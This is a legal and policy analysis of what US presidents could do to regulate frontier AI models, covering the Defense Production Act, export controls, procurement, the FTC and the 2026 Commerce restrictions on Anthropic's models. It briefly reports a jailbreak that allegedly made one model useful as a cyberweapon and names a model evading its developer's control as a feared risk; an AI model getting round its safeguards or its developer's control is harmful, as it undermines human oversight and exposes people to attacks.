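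On the day Trump issued his order for voluntary testing, OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was acting out of both real concern and self-interest, since such reviews would favour large companies.

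### What critics and defenders can make of this

Critics can say that the reporting duties had no effect that outsiders could observe. Developers tested their models both before and after the order. Nobody has identified a release that a company delayed or changed because it had to report to BIS. The government got access to models by agreement, and more developers agreed after the revocation than before it. At least one developer tightened its security when no federal reporting duty applied. If the order had constrained developers, revoking it should have had a more noticeable effect.

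Defenders can answer that this evidence comes from a policy that had barely begun. BIS sent one survey, when hardly any model crossed the threshold, and never began asking the quarterly questions that were supposed to influence companies' procedures. Any effect the survey had would be hard to detect, because the answers were confidential. A developer that added a biology test in February 2024 after reading BIS's questions would have had no reason to announce it.

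The critics have the stronger case on publication, access and releases, where outsiders can see what companies did and the order made no clear difference. There is too little public evidence to support either side on the quality of tests or the security of weights. The survey may have made some developers more careful, but the effect was probably small because it was a single questionnaire about things they had mostly promised to do already. A duty that never properly started cannot have changed much, so the defenders' reply is more an excuse for the order than evidence that it worked.

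Government files and companies' computers hold better evidence. BIS should still have its questions, the list of companies that received them, and the date and length of each answer. Those records would show who reported and whether BIS ever sent back an answer as inadequate. Officials' emails and call logs from the weeks after each answer might show whether anyone at BIS asked a company about a bad result.

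The companies' records would be more useful for judging cause and effect. The defenders would have strong evidence if a developer changed its test plan for a model soon after the survey arrived and its staff wrote that BIS's questions were the reason. The plans for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 would be especially useful, because both companies could have dropped tests after 20 January 2025 without having to tell anyone. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, it would help to know when the institutes gave each company their findings and when the company made its final decision to release.

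Because of the confidentiality rules, journalists are unlikely to get the companies' answers through freedom-of-information requests. A congressional committee or the Commerce Department's inspector general would have a better chance of seeing them. Either could publish how many companies answered and how often officials followed up, without revealing any company's secrets.

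## Whether the president could lawfully have gone further

Biden could probably have demanded fuller reports than the order did, and he had a respectable legal argument that he could make developers test their models. No statute clearly let him require every developer to get approval before releasing a large model, or order an American company to stop training one. Critics can therefore fairly blame the White House for the lack of compulsory tests, but the lack of licensing was mostly Congress's responsibility.

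The July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI is the widest survey of the president's options. It considers whether the government could use existing law to track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models. It concludes that the government could not, though officials might achieve parts of such a regime. The memorandum deliberately includes some far-fetched ideas, and it doesn't estimate the odds that any of them would survive a lawsuit, because too much would depend on how an agency used the power. The judgments in this table are therefore rough estimates for 2023, based on the memorandum and the wording of the statutes.

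| Power | More reporting | Compulsory tests | Approval before release | Order to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 (demand information) | Likely | Arguable | No | No |
| DPA section 708 (approve voluntary agreements) | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| DPA Title I (direct contracts and supplies) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Export controls (license transfers to foreigners) | As a licence condition | As a licence condition | For unpublished weights going abroad | No |
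| IEEPA (restrict foreign transactions) | Foreign deals only | Foreign deals only | Foreign deals only | Foreign customers of American clouds only |
| Federal contracts (set conditions for suppliers) | Contractors only | Contractors only | Contractors only | Contractors only, and doubtful |
| FTC Act (act against unfair or deceptive conduct) | Likely, through industry studies | Through settlements | Through settlements | Only after a violation |
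| Communications Act, section 606(c) (close certain devices in an emergency) | No | No | No | Only on an extreme reading |

### Whether the DPA covered even the reports

Some opponents thought the order had already gone too far. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the DPA allowed the reporting duties. One argument was that the act is "about production… not restriction". Another was that AI did not present a national emergency.

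Neither argument seriously weakens the case for a reporting duty. A company that answers questions can still produce whatever it likes, and section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency first. The act also defines "national defense" broadly, to include homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure, and preparations to limit the effects of a hazard on civilians. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which quotes this definition, left open whether the order's disclosures fit it. They seem to fit fairly easily, at least for models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

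The better objection was that the duty had no end date, unlike BIS's one-off surveys. The Institute for Law & AI called this unusual and saw a troubling hint of executive overreach, although it found the opponents' public arguments "legally dubious". It noted that President George H. W. Bush, when Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, said that using section 705 to collect companies' data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. But a president's remark does not bind a court, and in 2003 Congress expressly added studies of the defence industry to section 705.

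The reporting requirement would therefore probably have survived a lawsuit. The president could probably also have lawfully required fuller reports, such as testers' transcripts or prompt notice of a theft, because these too are just information.

Compulsory tests are harder to justify, because a test creates new information. The government could have argued that BIS surveys already make companies do some work to produce their answers, and that a bioweapons test is the same kind of work. A judge might have replied that running weeks of experiments is a very different burden from filling in a form. Section 705 lets the president "obtain" information, a word that does not clearly cover ordering a company to discover it.

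Officials could instead have tried to run the tests themselves. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, say the DPA's information power includes inspecting companies' "books, records and properties". A model is arguably a company's property, so government testers could have asked to examine it on the developer's machines. But Ball and Frazier think forcing a company to disclose a model to the government does not fit neatly into any part of the DPA. They call Title VII, which contains section 705, a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the act and were never meant to confer sweeping powers.

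A May 2026 analysis of a review system that the Trump administration was considering concluded that the president lacked authority to make it mandatory. The analysis may have underrated inspection on a company's premises, which demands less than requiring the company to hand over the weights. Still, nobody has tried such an inspection on a model, and an agency that relied on it would have been taking a risk.

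Title VII offered a safer route for developers willing to cooperate. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements between competitors, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Developers could have agreed to common safety standards or to slower increases in the size of training runs, though any company could have declined to join. The Institute for Law & AI thought such agreements might work as a voluntary imitation of licensing. The power is usable in practice, since Trump used it in June 2026 to help arms makers sort out munitions supplies, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

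Section 703 of the same title lets agency heads hire people from outside the normal civil service and pay them more, which might have brought BIS some of the technical experts it lacked.

### Whether the DPA could have stopped a model

Anyone who thinks Biden could have blocked a dangerous model under the DPA has to rely on Title I, the act's main power of compulsion. Title I's priorities power lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. The allocation power goes further and lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

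Samuel Hammond, who expected the government to block a dangerous model or even have it deleted, told Henshall that the DPA's powers were "pretty broad under the national security umbrella". The Act's text gives this view some support, as does official guidance, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, that agencies can use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, all of which people fear AI might cause.

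The government's past use of the Defense Production Act does little to support Hammond's inference that a power to make companies produce things is also a power to make them stop. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the act's priorities power to get more N95 masks and ventilators made on the government's timetable. That history better fits Charles Blanchard's view that it would be "a stretch" to use the act against the developer of an unsafe model.

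But the slogan about production and restriction is also too simple. Rationing is a restriction, and the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued a temporary rule under the DPA that stopped companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval, so the Institute for Law & AI seems to be wrong that nobody had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The rule is about as close to a licence as the DPA has come in recent times. However, the agency was responding to a shortage of masks in American hospitals, and a shortage would not have been the reason for holding back a dangerous model.

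According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Defense Production Act applies this condition to controls on a material's general distribution. Advanced chips were scarce in 2023, but a trained model is not scarce in the same way, since its owner can copy it for almost nothing.

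That is why the boldest proposals target chips or working time. The Institute for Law & AI says officials could allocate chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or order companies that failed them to put other work first. It calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and considers it unlikely.

Both plans have practical problems too. To allocate chips, the president would have had to show that the defence programmes could not otherwise get enough of them, which would have been hard to argue when the real aim was safety. To crowd out a training run, the government would have had to place genuine orders and pay for them. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, filling the smallest reportable cluster, 50,000 H100s, for a year would have cost about $876 million, more than four times BIS's whole budget. The developer could still have trained its model on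 another cluster.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to go further under Title I of the DPA than any president had with an AI company. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth warned that he could use the DPA to make the company supply Claude anyway.

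Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, published the day after the meeting, distinguishes between the Pentagon's two possible aims of getting the existing Claude without the contract's usage restrictions and getting a Claude retrained to remove the caution Anthropic had built into it.

The first demand had a reasonable legal basis. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and the allocation power covers services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, as saying that neither argument was "a slam dunk". He thinks the breadth of the allocation wording slightly favours the government.

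The legal case for forced retraining was much weaker because an order to retrain looks like a demand for a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, argues that if Congress had wanted companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply, the DPA should have said so clearly. Some agencies disagree, and the government could also point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request in one of those cases, though the law there was vaguer than the DPA.

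Hegseth's threat shows which arguments each side has, but it doesn't settle who would win, because it wasn't a court ruling. He was also trying to obtain a model with fewer safeguards, the opposite of what the order's critics wanted. But the same arguments apply to a safety order, and they mostly count against its legality.

A judge who would hesitate to make Anthropic strip safeguards out of Claude should also hesitate to make a developer retrain a model to add them, since both orders require building something new. An order to withdraw or delete a model fits the statute even less well, because the government would be neither buying anything nor deciding who gets a scarce supply. The one point in a regulator's favour is the phrase "upon such conditions". If courts let the Pentagon rewrite the terms on which it buys a model, a later president might claim the same power over the terms on which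 the public gets it. That would be a large step beyond the Pentagon's case, in which the government was a customer.

A president may not need to win in court to get a company to cooperate. Baker observed that merely having a power available can be enough, and Rozenshtein suspected that Hegseth was relying on this. Biden could have made a similar threat privately to a developer that reported an alarming result. Because the DPA carries criminal penalties, Bullock expected a company in Anthropic's position to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Even a legally dubious order might therefore have delayed a release by about a week.

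Republicans had called Biden's reporting duties "overreach". Rozenshtein drily noted that Hegseth was now threatening something far more coercive.

### Export controls and foreign transactions

Export controls gave Biden his strongest power over a finished model if the concern was foreigners obtaining it. BIS lists more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export to at least some countries. The Institute for Law & AI stresses that the regulations define exports broadly, so a company can export an item by showing it to a foreign national inside the United States or by posting non-public data on the internet.

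BIS could have added the weights of very large models to its export control list in 2023. It did something similar in a rule on chips and weights that it published in January 2025, five days before Trump took office. A developer covered by such a control would need permission to install its model in a foreign datacentre, and perhaps to let some of its foreign engineers work on it.

BIS could have acted more quickly on a single worrying model by sending an is-informed letter, which it uses to tell one company that it immediately needs a licence, without a public rule or comment period. BIS sent one to Nvidia on 26 August 2022 about certain chips bound for China and Russia, and the Trump administration used the same power on frontier models in June 2026. BIS must base the letter on a risk of a forbidden use, such as making biological weapons. A developer's own report that its model could help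 with a pathogen would have been excellent evidence of that risk. The order could therefore have told BIS to consider a letter whenever a developer reported such a result, which would have answered the criticism that a reported danger triggered no action.

Developers would have found these decisions hard to challenge in court because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Companies can mainly argue only that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

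Export controls leave large gaps, though. An American company that trains a model in the United States and sells it to Americans exports nothing. A foreigner who types questions into a chatbot on an American server never receives the weights, which makes the service harder to describe as an export. A separate rule bars Americans from providing any "support" that they know may help someone make weapons of mass destruction, but a company with millions of customers seldom knows what any one of them is doing.

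BIS's export regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain and redistribute, which leaves a gap for open-weight models. Oddly, a company therefore faces tighter controls on weights it keeps secret than on weights it gives away. BIS created this exemption by regulation and could try to narrow it, but doing so would raise First Amendment problems.

IEEPA could have supported something closer to pre-approval. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the president might make American developers pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad, or make foreign developers follow security rules before they sell in the United States. For a company with many foreign customers, the evaluation requirement would feel much like a licence. But IEEPA requires an emergency that originates at least substantially outside the country, and an American company's own model is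 hard to describe that way. The 2015 emergency over foreign hackers would have covered cyber risks and probably little else.

IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions that Trump had placed on TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of these exemptions. Chatbot answers seem to fit the exemption for informational materials at least as well as TikTok videos do.

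### Contracts, consumer law and the power to close devices

The president has considerable freedom to decide what the government buys. Under federal procurement law, courts generally ask whether the conditions he puts on contracts have a "reasonably close nexus" to an economical and efficient purchasing system. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an order putting safety conditions in all government AI contracts would probably pass this test. It suggests the conditions could even forbid a contractor to publish an advanced model until a review had found it safe.

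The memorandum suggests forbidding federal contractors to do business with companies that ignore the conditions, so that the conditions also affect developers that do not sell to the government. This would have been a serious threat, because frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all want federal contracts.

According to the memorandum, such a condition would be novel and aggressive but would probably survive in court. This looks too optimistic. In 2022 and early 2023, several federal appeals courts refused to let Biden use the same procurement law to make contractors' employees get vaccinated against COVID-19, though another court sided with him. In October 2023, a condition on the model the government was buying would have been fairly safe, but one covering everything the developer made, or companies with no government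 contract, would have invited the same objection as the vaccine rule.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had useful powers, but it was independent of the White House in 2023, so the order could only encourage it to use them. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission demand confidential business information for a study without alleging wrongdoing. It used this power in January 2024 to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their investments and partnerships. If a court had struck down the DPA reporting requirement, the FTC could have used section 6(b) to collect some of the same information.

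The FTC has also come closer than any other agency to having AI models destroyed. In several data protection settlements, companies agreed to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. To act against a dangerous frontier model, the commission would normally have to show that releasing it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. The Institute for Law & AI quotes commentators who thought this authority would be an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.

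The FTC would have an easier case against a developer that publicly committed to testing a model for dangers and then skipped the tests, because it could argue that the developer had deceived its customers.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only power on the list that expressly lets a president shut machines down. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may shut down any device that emits radiation between 10 kHz and 100 GHz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computer chips run at frequencies in that range, but a datacentre is hard to classify as a navigational aid, and Congress was thinking of radio stations that might guide enemy aircraft. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no president has used the power. Ball and Frazier dismissed both this act and IEEPA in two sentences.

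A few other laws might each have helped against a particular danger. Under a 1989 statute on biological weapons, the government can ask a court to stop someone from knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to develop them. Nobody has used it against the maker of a general-purpose tool, and a developer that merely knows some customer might misuse its model is probably not "knowingly" helping anyone. The Atomic Energy Act allows court orders to protect nuclear weapons secrets, which a very capable model might derive independently. Under either law, the government would have had to sue over a single model, with a good chance of losing.

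### Limits that apply to every statute

Judges had also become more sceptical of presidents who found new powers in old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, the government needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of vast economic or political importance. In June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order, the Supreme Court had relied on the doctrine to stop him from cancelling student debt. An attempt to license the whole frontier AI industry under a 1950 law about defence supplies would have been an obvious target for a similar challenge.

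Rozenshtein fairly counters that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. But he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. The reporting duties were much less open to legal challenge, because Congress had expressly allowed the president to collect information and the cost to companies was small.

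For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which required judges to decide for themselves what the statute meant. A lawsuit against the order would probably have reached its important stages after this ruling, so BIS could not have counted on judges deferring to its reading.

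The ruling affects the DPA less than one might expect. The Court accepted that Congress can leave a decision to the government, for instance by using words like "appropriate", and the DPA repeatedly lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate". A judge would probably still defer to the president's view that the defence industry needs certain information. But the judge would decide independently whether a duty to run tests counts as obtaining information, or whether blocking a release counts as allocating a service.

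By February 2026, the Supreme Court had also struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had based on IEEPA. The ruling made it harder for any president to justify a licensing system under that statute. It threatened the order's cloud provisions less. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but it does let the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve foreigners, which clearly covers demanding records about foreign customers.

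The First Amendment would have been the main obstacle to any rule about publishing models. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that had stopped people from publishing encryption software, because code can be protected speech and American judges most dislike censorship that requires permission before speaking. Requiring a licence to post model weights online would look similar. The government's best reply is that source code can express ideas to a human reader, while weights only make a computer do something. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this difference makes weights easier to restrict than code, but calls the law very uncertain.

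Developers could also claim that training is a form of editing, since they choose which values a model expresses. Rozenshtein notes that in 2024 the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the idea should extend. If the claim succeeded, it would weaken rules about what a model may say far more than rules about protecting weights from theft. A limit on how much computation a company may use also seems safer, because it applies regardless of what the model says. The First Amendment is therefore a stronger argument against restrictions on open-weight releases than against restrictions on private models, which BIS can control much as it controls other unpublished software.

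### Whether the DPA is still in force

The DPA has an expiry date, which would have weakened any permanent system built on it. When Biden signed the order, the act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress let it lapse and restored it in November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title.

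Congress briefly renewed the DPA again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the final law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defence production among the powers it extended. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that Congress had still not agreed on a new stopgap as of 30 November. The most likely outcome was another temporary funding law lasting until February or March. That law would extend the DPA only if Congress again included a clause to do so.

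If the act lapsed, section 705 and Title I would expire, but the power to approve voluntary agreements would remain, because Congress made that section permanent. A long-term renewal might narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the DPA to 2031. It would also limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the bill, a president who wanted to act quickly against a dangerous model would first have to declare an emergency.

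### The strongest order with a fair chance in court

Biden's lawyers could have combined the safer parts of these powers. An ambitious but defensible order in October 2023 might have contained the following:

- **Fuller reports under section 705:** developers would have had to notify BIS of alarming results and thefts of weights within a few days, and to list the dangers for which they had not tested.
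- **Compulsory tests for a short list of dangers:** this would have been the riskiest part, so the lawyers should have drafted it separately, so that a judge could strike it out and leave the reports standing.
- **Conditions in AI contracts:** any developer that sold a frontier model to the government would have had to let federal experts test it before release and meet a minimum standard of security for its weights.
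- **Export licences for the largest unpublished models:** BIS would also have had to consider an is-informed letter whenever a report showed serious help with weapons of mass destruction.
- **A standing offer of antitrust protection under section 708:** developers could then have agreed on a common pause if one of them found something frightening.

There was a case for leaving out compulsory tests. They would have given developers more reason to sue than disclosure did, and a judge who thought they overreached might have scrutinized the reporting requirement more closely too. But the export and contract provisions would have carried little of that risk, and the order left out both.

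Such an order would have changed what happened after a company reported a dangerous model, and would have given the company strong reasons to delay its release. If a red team had found that a new model gave amateurs real help with a pathogen, BIS would have heard within days and could have required a licence before the weights went abroad. Federal buyers could have refused the model, and rival developers could have lawfully discussed a pause.

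Even under a stronger order, a developer could still have released its model to the American public immediately. No official could have stopped the training run, required proof of safety before it began, or withdrawn the model after release. A developer that had no government contracts and kept its model weights in the United States would have faced only the reporting requirements and, if they survived in court, the testing requirements. The order would also have done almost nothing about open-weight models, where the export rules have their widest exemption and First Amendment protection is strongest. It would not have satisfied Bengio and colleagues, who wanted a government that could halt development, or Green-Lowe, who wanted minimum standards for every developer.

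## What the government's 2026 restrictions on frontier models show

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took a frontier model off the market with a letter to one company. No president had tried this before, so lawyers had only been able to guess whether the law allowed it. The episode is only a partial test of the claim that Biden could have done little more than collect reports, because the restriction lasted 18 days and ended before any court had ruled on it.

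### The voluntary order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which imposed no requirements on developers. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not have been covered.

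Under the framework, as described in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials would get up to 30 days with a model before its release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public would get the model later still, though people often describe the 30 days as running up to public release.

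Unlike Biden's order, Trump's provided for officials to test a model, but only if the developer agreed. It also stated that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause resulted from a dispute inside the administration. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar and still an adviser, pushed for the ban on licensing. He also got the review period shortened to 30 days and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness.

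The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

The clause on licensing limited what officials could do under only one section of the order, and it left BIS's export powers unchanged.

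### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and the more capable Mythos 5 for selected organisations. On 12 June, it received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. This applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

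Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in BIS's regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

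Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commerce Department did | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nothing | The public | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | Required a licence for all foreign access | None | None |
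| 26 June | Exempted a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 | None | The listed partners |
| 30 June | Withdrew the controls | The public, from 1 July | Selected organisations, with no licence needed |

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbreak could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it useful as a cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

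Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It adds that the government gave the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

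Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because neither side published enough evidence. Voluntary testing had not prevented it. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

It is also unclear how carefully the government checked the danger before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI, the department's testing centre, handled such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said they didn't need to.

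The government relaxed the restriction in stages. In his second letter, Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" for certain partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with the model again, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Four days later Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

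### GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of to everyone, as it had planned. Altman called the change "bad news" and said he had made it at the government's request.

OpenAI and the press described the government's role differently. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that officials would approve customers case by case and that nobody outside knew their criteria.

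No letter forced OpenAI to do this, and the company described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Still, the government had just shut down a competitor's best models, and OpenAI said it did not want government previews to become the norm. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

This is probably the clearest case so far of a frontier developer delaying a public release in the United States because the federal government asked it to. There is no public evidence that the order's reporting duties ever had that effect.

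### Whether the letter was lawful

Rozenshtein found the legal basis for the letter "plausible" but thought it depended on what the Commerce Department was controlling. Export law fits model weights best. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected foreign engineers and almost none of Fable's users.

The department might instead have been controlling the models' output. BIS's regulations cover "information necessary" to develop or use certain controlled items, and a working cyberattack might count. That would help the government justify restricting dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreigner, including those who wanted help with an essay, it would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers.

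The hardest question was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cited three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law was inadequate.

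Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reached a similar view from the wording of the regulations. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if somebody "releases" it, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable's users never saw the weights or the code.

The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the regulations don't treat handing over finished software inside the country as an export of this kind.

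The military-intelligence ground justified such a wide ban even less well. It concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians as well as Russians and did not say which military uses worried him. Mayer Brown thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world because of that fear.

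Harvard Law Review also suggested that Anthropic might qualify for the exception for published software. This argument looks less promising, since Anthropic had published a service and nobody could obtain or pass on the model itself. But the Commerce Department would have had some trouble making this objection, because if letting people query Fable amounted to giving them the model, then Anthropic had arguably given it to the public.

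The government therefore had a fair case for keeping the weights from foreign engineers and a poor one for cutting off ordinary users abroad.

No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The company dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

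Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Her decision concerned a different power and does not settle the export question. But she examined the government's national security claim and found that its conduct did not match its stated fears, which suggests some judges would scrutinize a letter like Lutnick's.

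### What Biden could have done with such a letter

Export controls gave no official the formal power to withdraw a model from American users, but the letter had that effect within an evening. The statute behind it dates from 2018, so the Biden administration had it too. People used GPT-4 over the internet, much as they used Fable, and OpenAI presumably could not have sorted millions of users by nationality overnight either. A letter from the Commerce Department in late 2023 might have had the same effect.

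That counts against the strongest defence of the order, that the White House had already used every power it had, but supports the narrower complaint that the order should have provided for some response to alarming reports. A developer's own report would also have been better evidence than a jailbreak passed to the White House by one of Anthropic's partners, if that is how the 2026 case began.

But the government had much less to act on in 2023. BIS believed that virtually no model in use crossed the order's threshold, and there was no public sign of a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos. A letter about GPT-4 would have been based on a guess, and a developer could have challenged it on the same grounds that Legion raised. The Trump administration accepted that legal risk, and the dispute ended before the administration lost anything. A restriction that lasted months would probably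 have led to a ruling.

The letter also did not stop training. Anthropic kept its weights and could go on developing new models with its American staff. The ban on foreign employees may have slowed that work, and Rozenshtein noted that it might even have shut out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. But any such slowdown would have been accidental, which is very different from an order to halt a training run.

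Even the withdrawal from American users was a side effect. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have complied with the letter and kept serving Americans. The June episode gave every frontier developer a reason to build such checks, so the next letter might not interrupt service to Americans.

The use of export controls also depended on the kind of danger. These controls exist to keep things away from foreigners, and a foreign spy using an American model to break into networks is close to the case that Congress had in mind. Congress was not thinking of an American amateur making a pathogen, or of a model evading its developer's control, though both were among the risks that the order's drafters and critics feared most. A letter also cannot recall an open-weight model after its release.

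Finally, Lutnick published no test that Anthropic had failed and no standard that other companies could follow to avoid a similar letter. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained and printed it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that the Commerce Department sends private letters fairly regularly, often to chip companies and often before it writes a public rule, but that none had reached this far. The critics who asked for minimum standards in 2023 would have gained little from the letter.

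### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress had urged Biden to use his existing powers. In August, Adam Conner, who leads its technology policy work, objected to the Trump administration's restrictions in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The administration decided what standards a model had to meet, who got it early, and when the public could have it, without clear authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret.

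Conner mainly fears favouritism. Officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model but not the other, or hold back a company's model while a competitor with ties to the president released its own. They could also demand changes to a model's outputs in return for approval. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's label when it sent the letter, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

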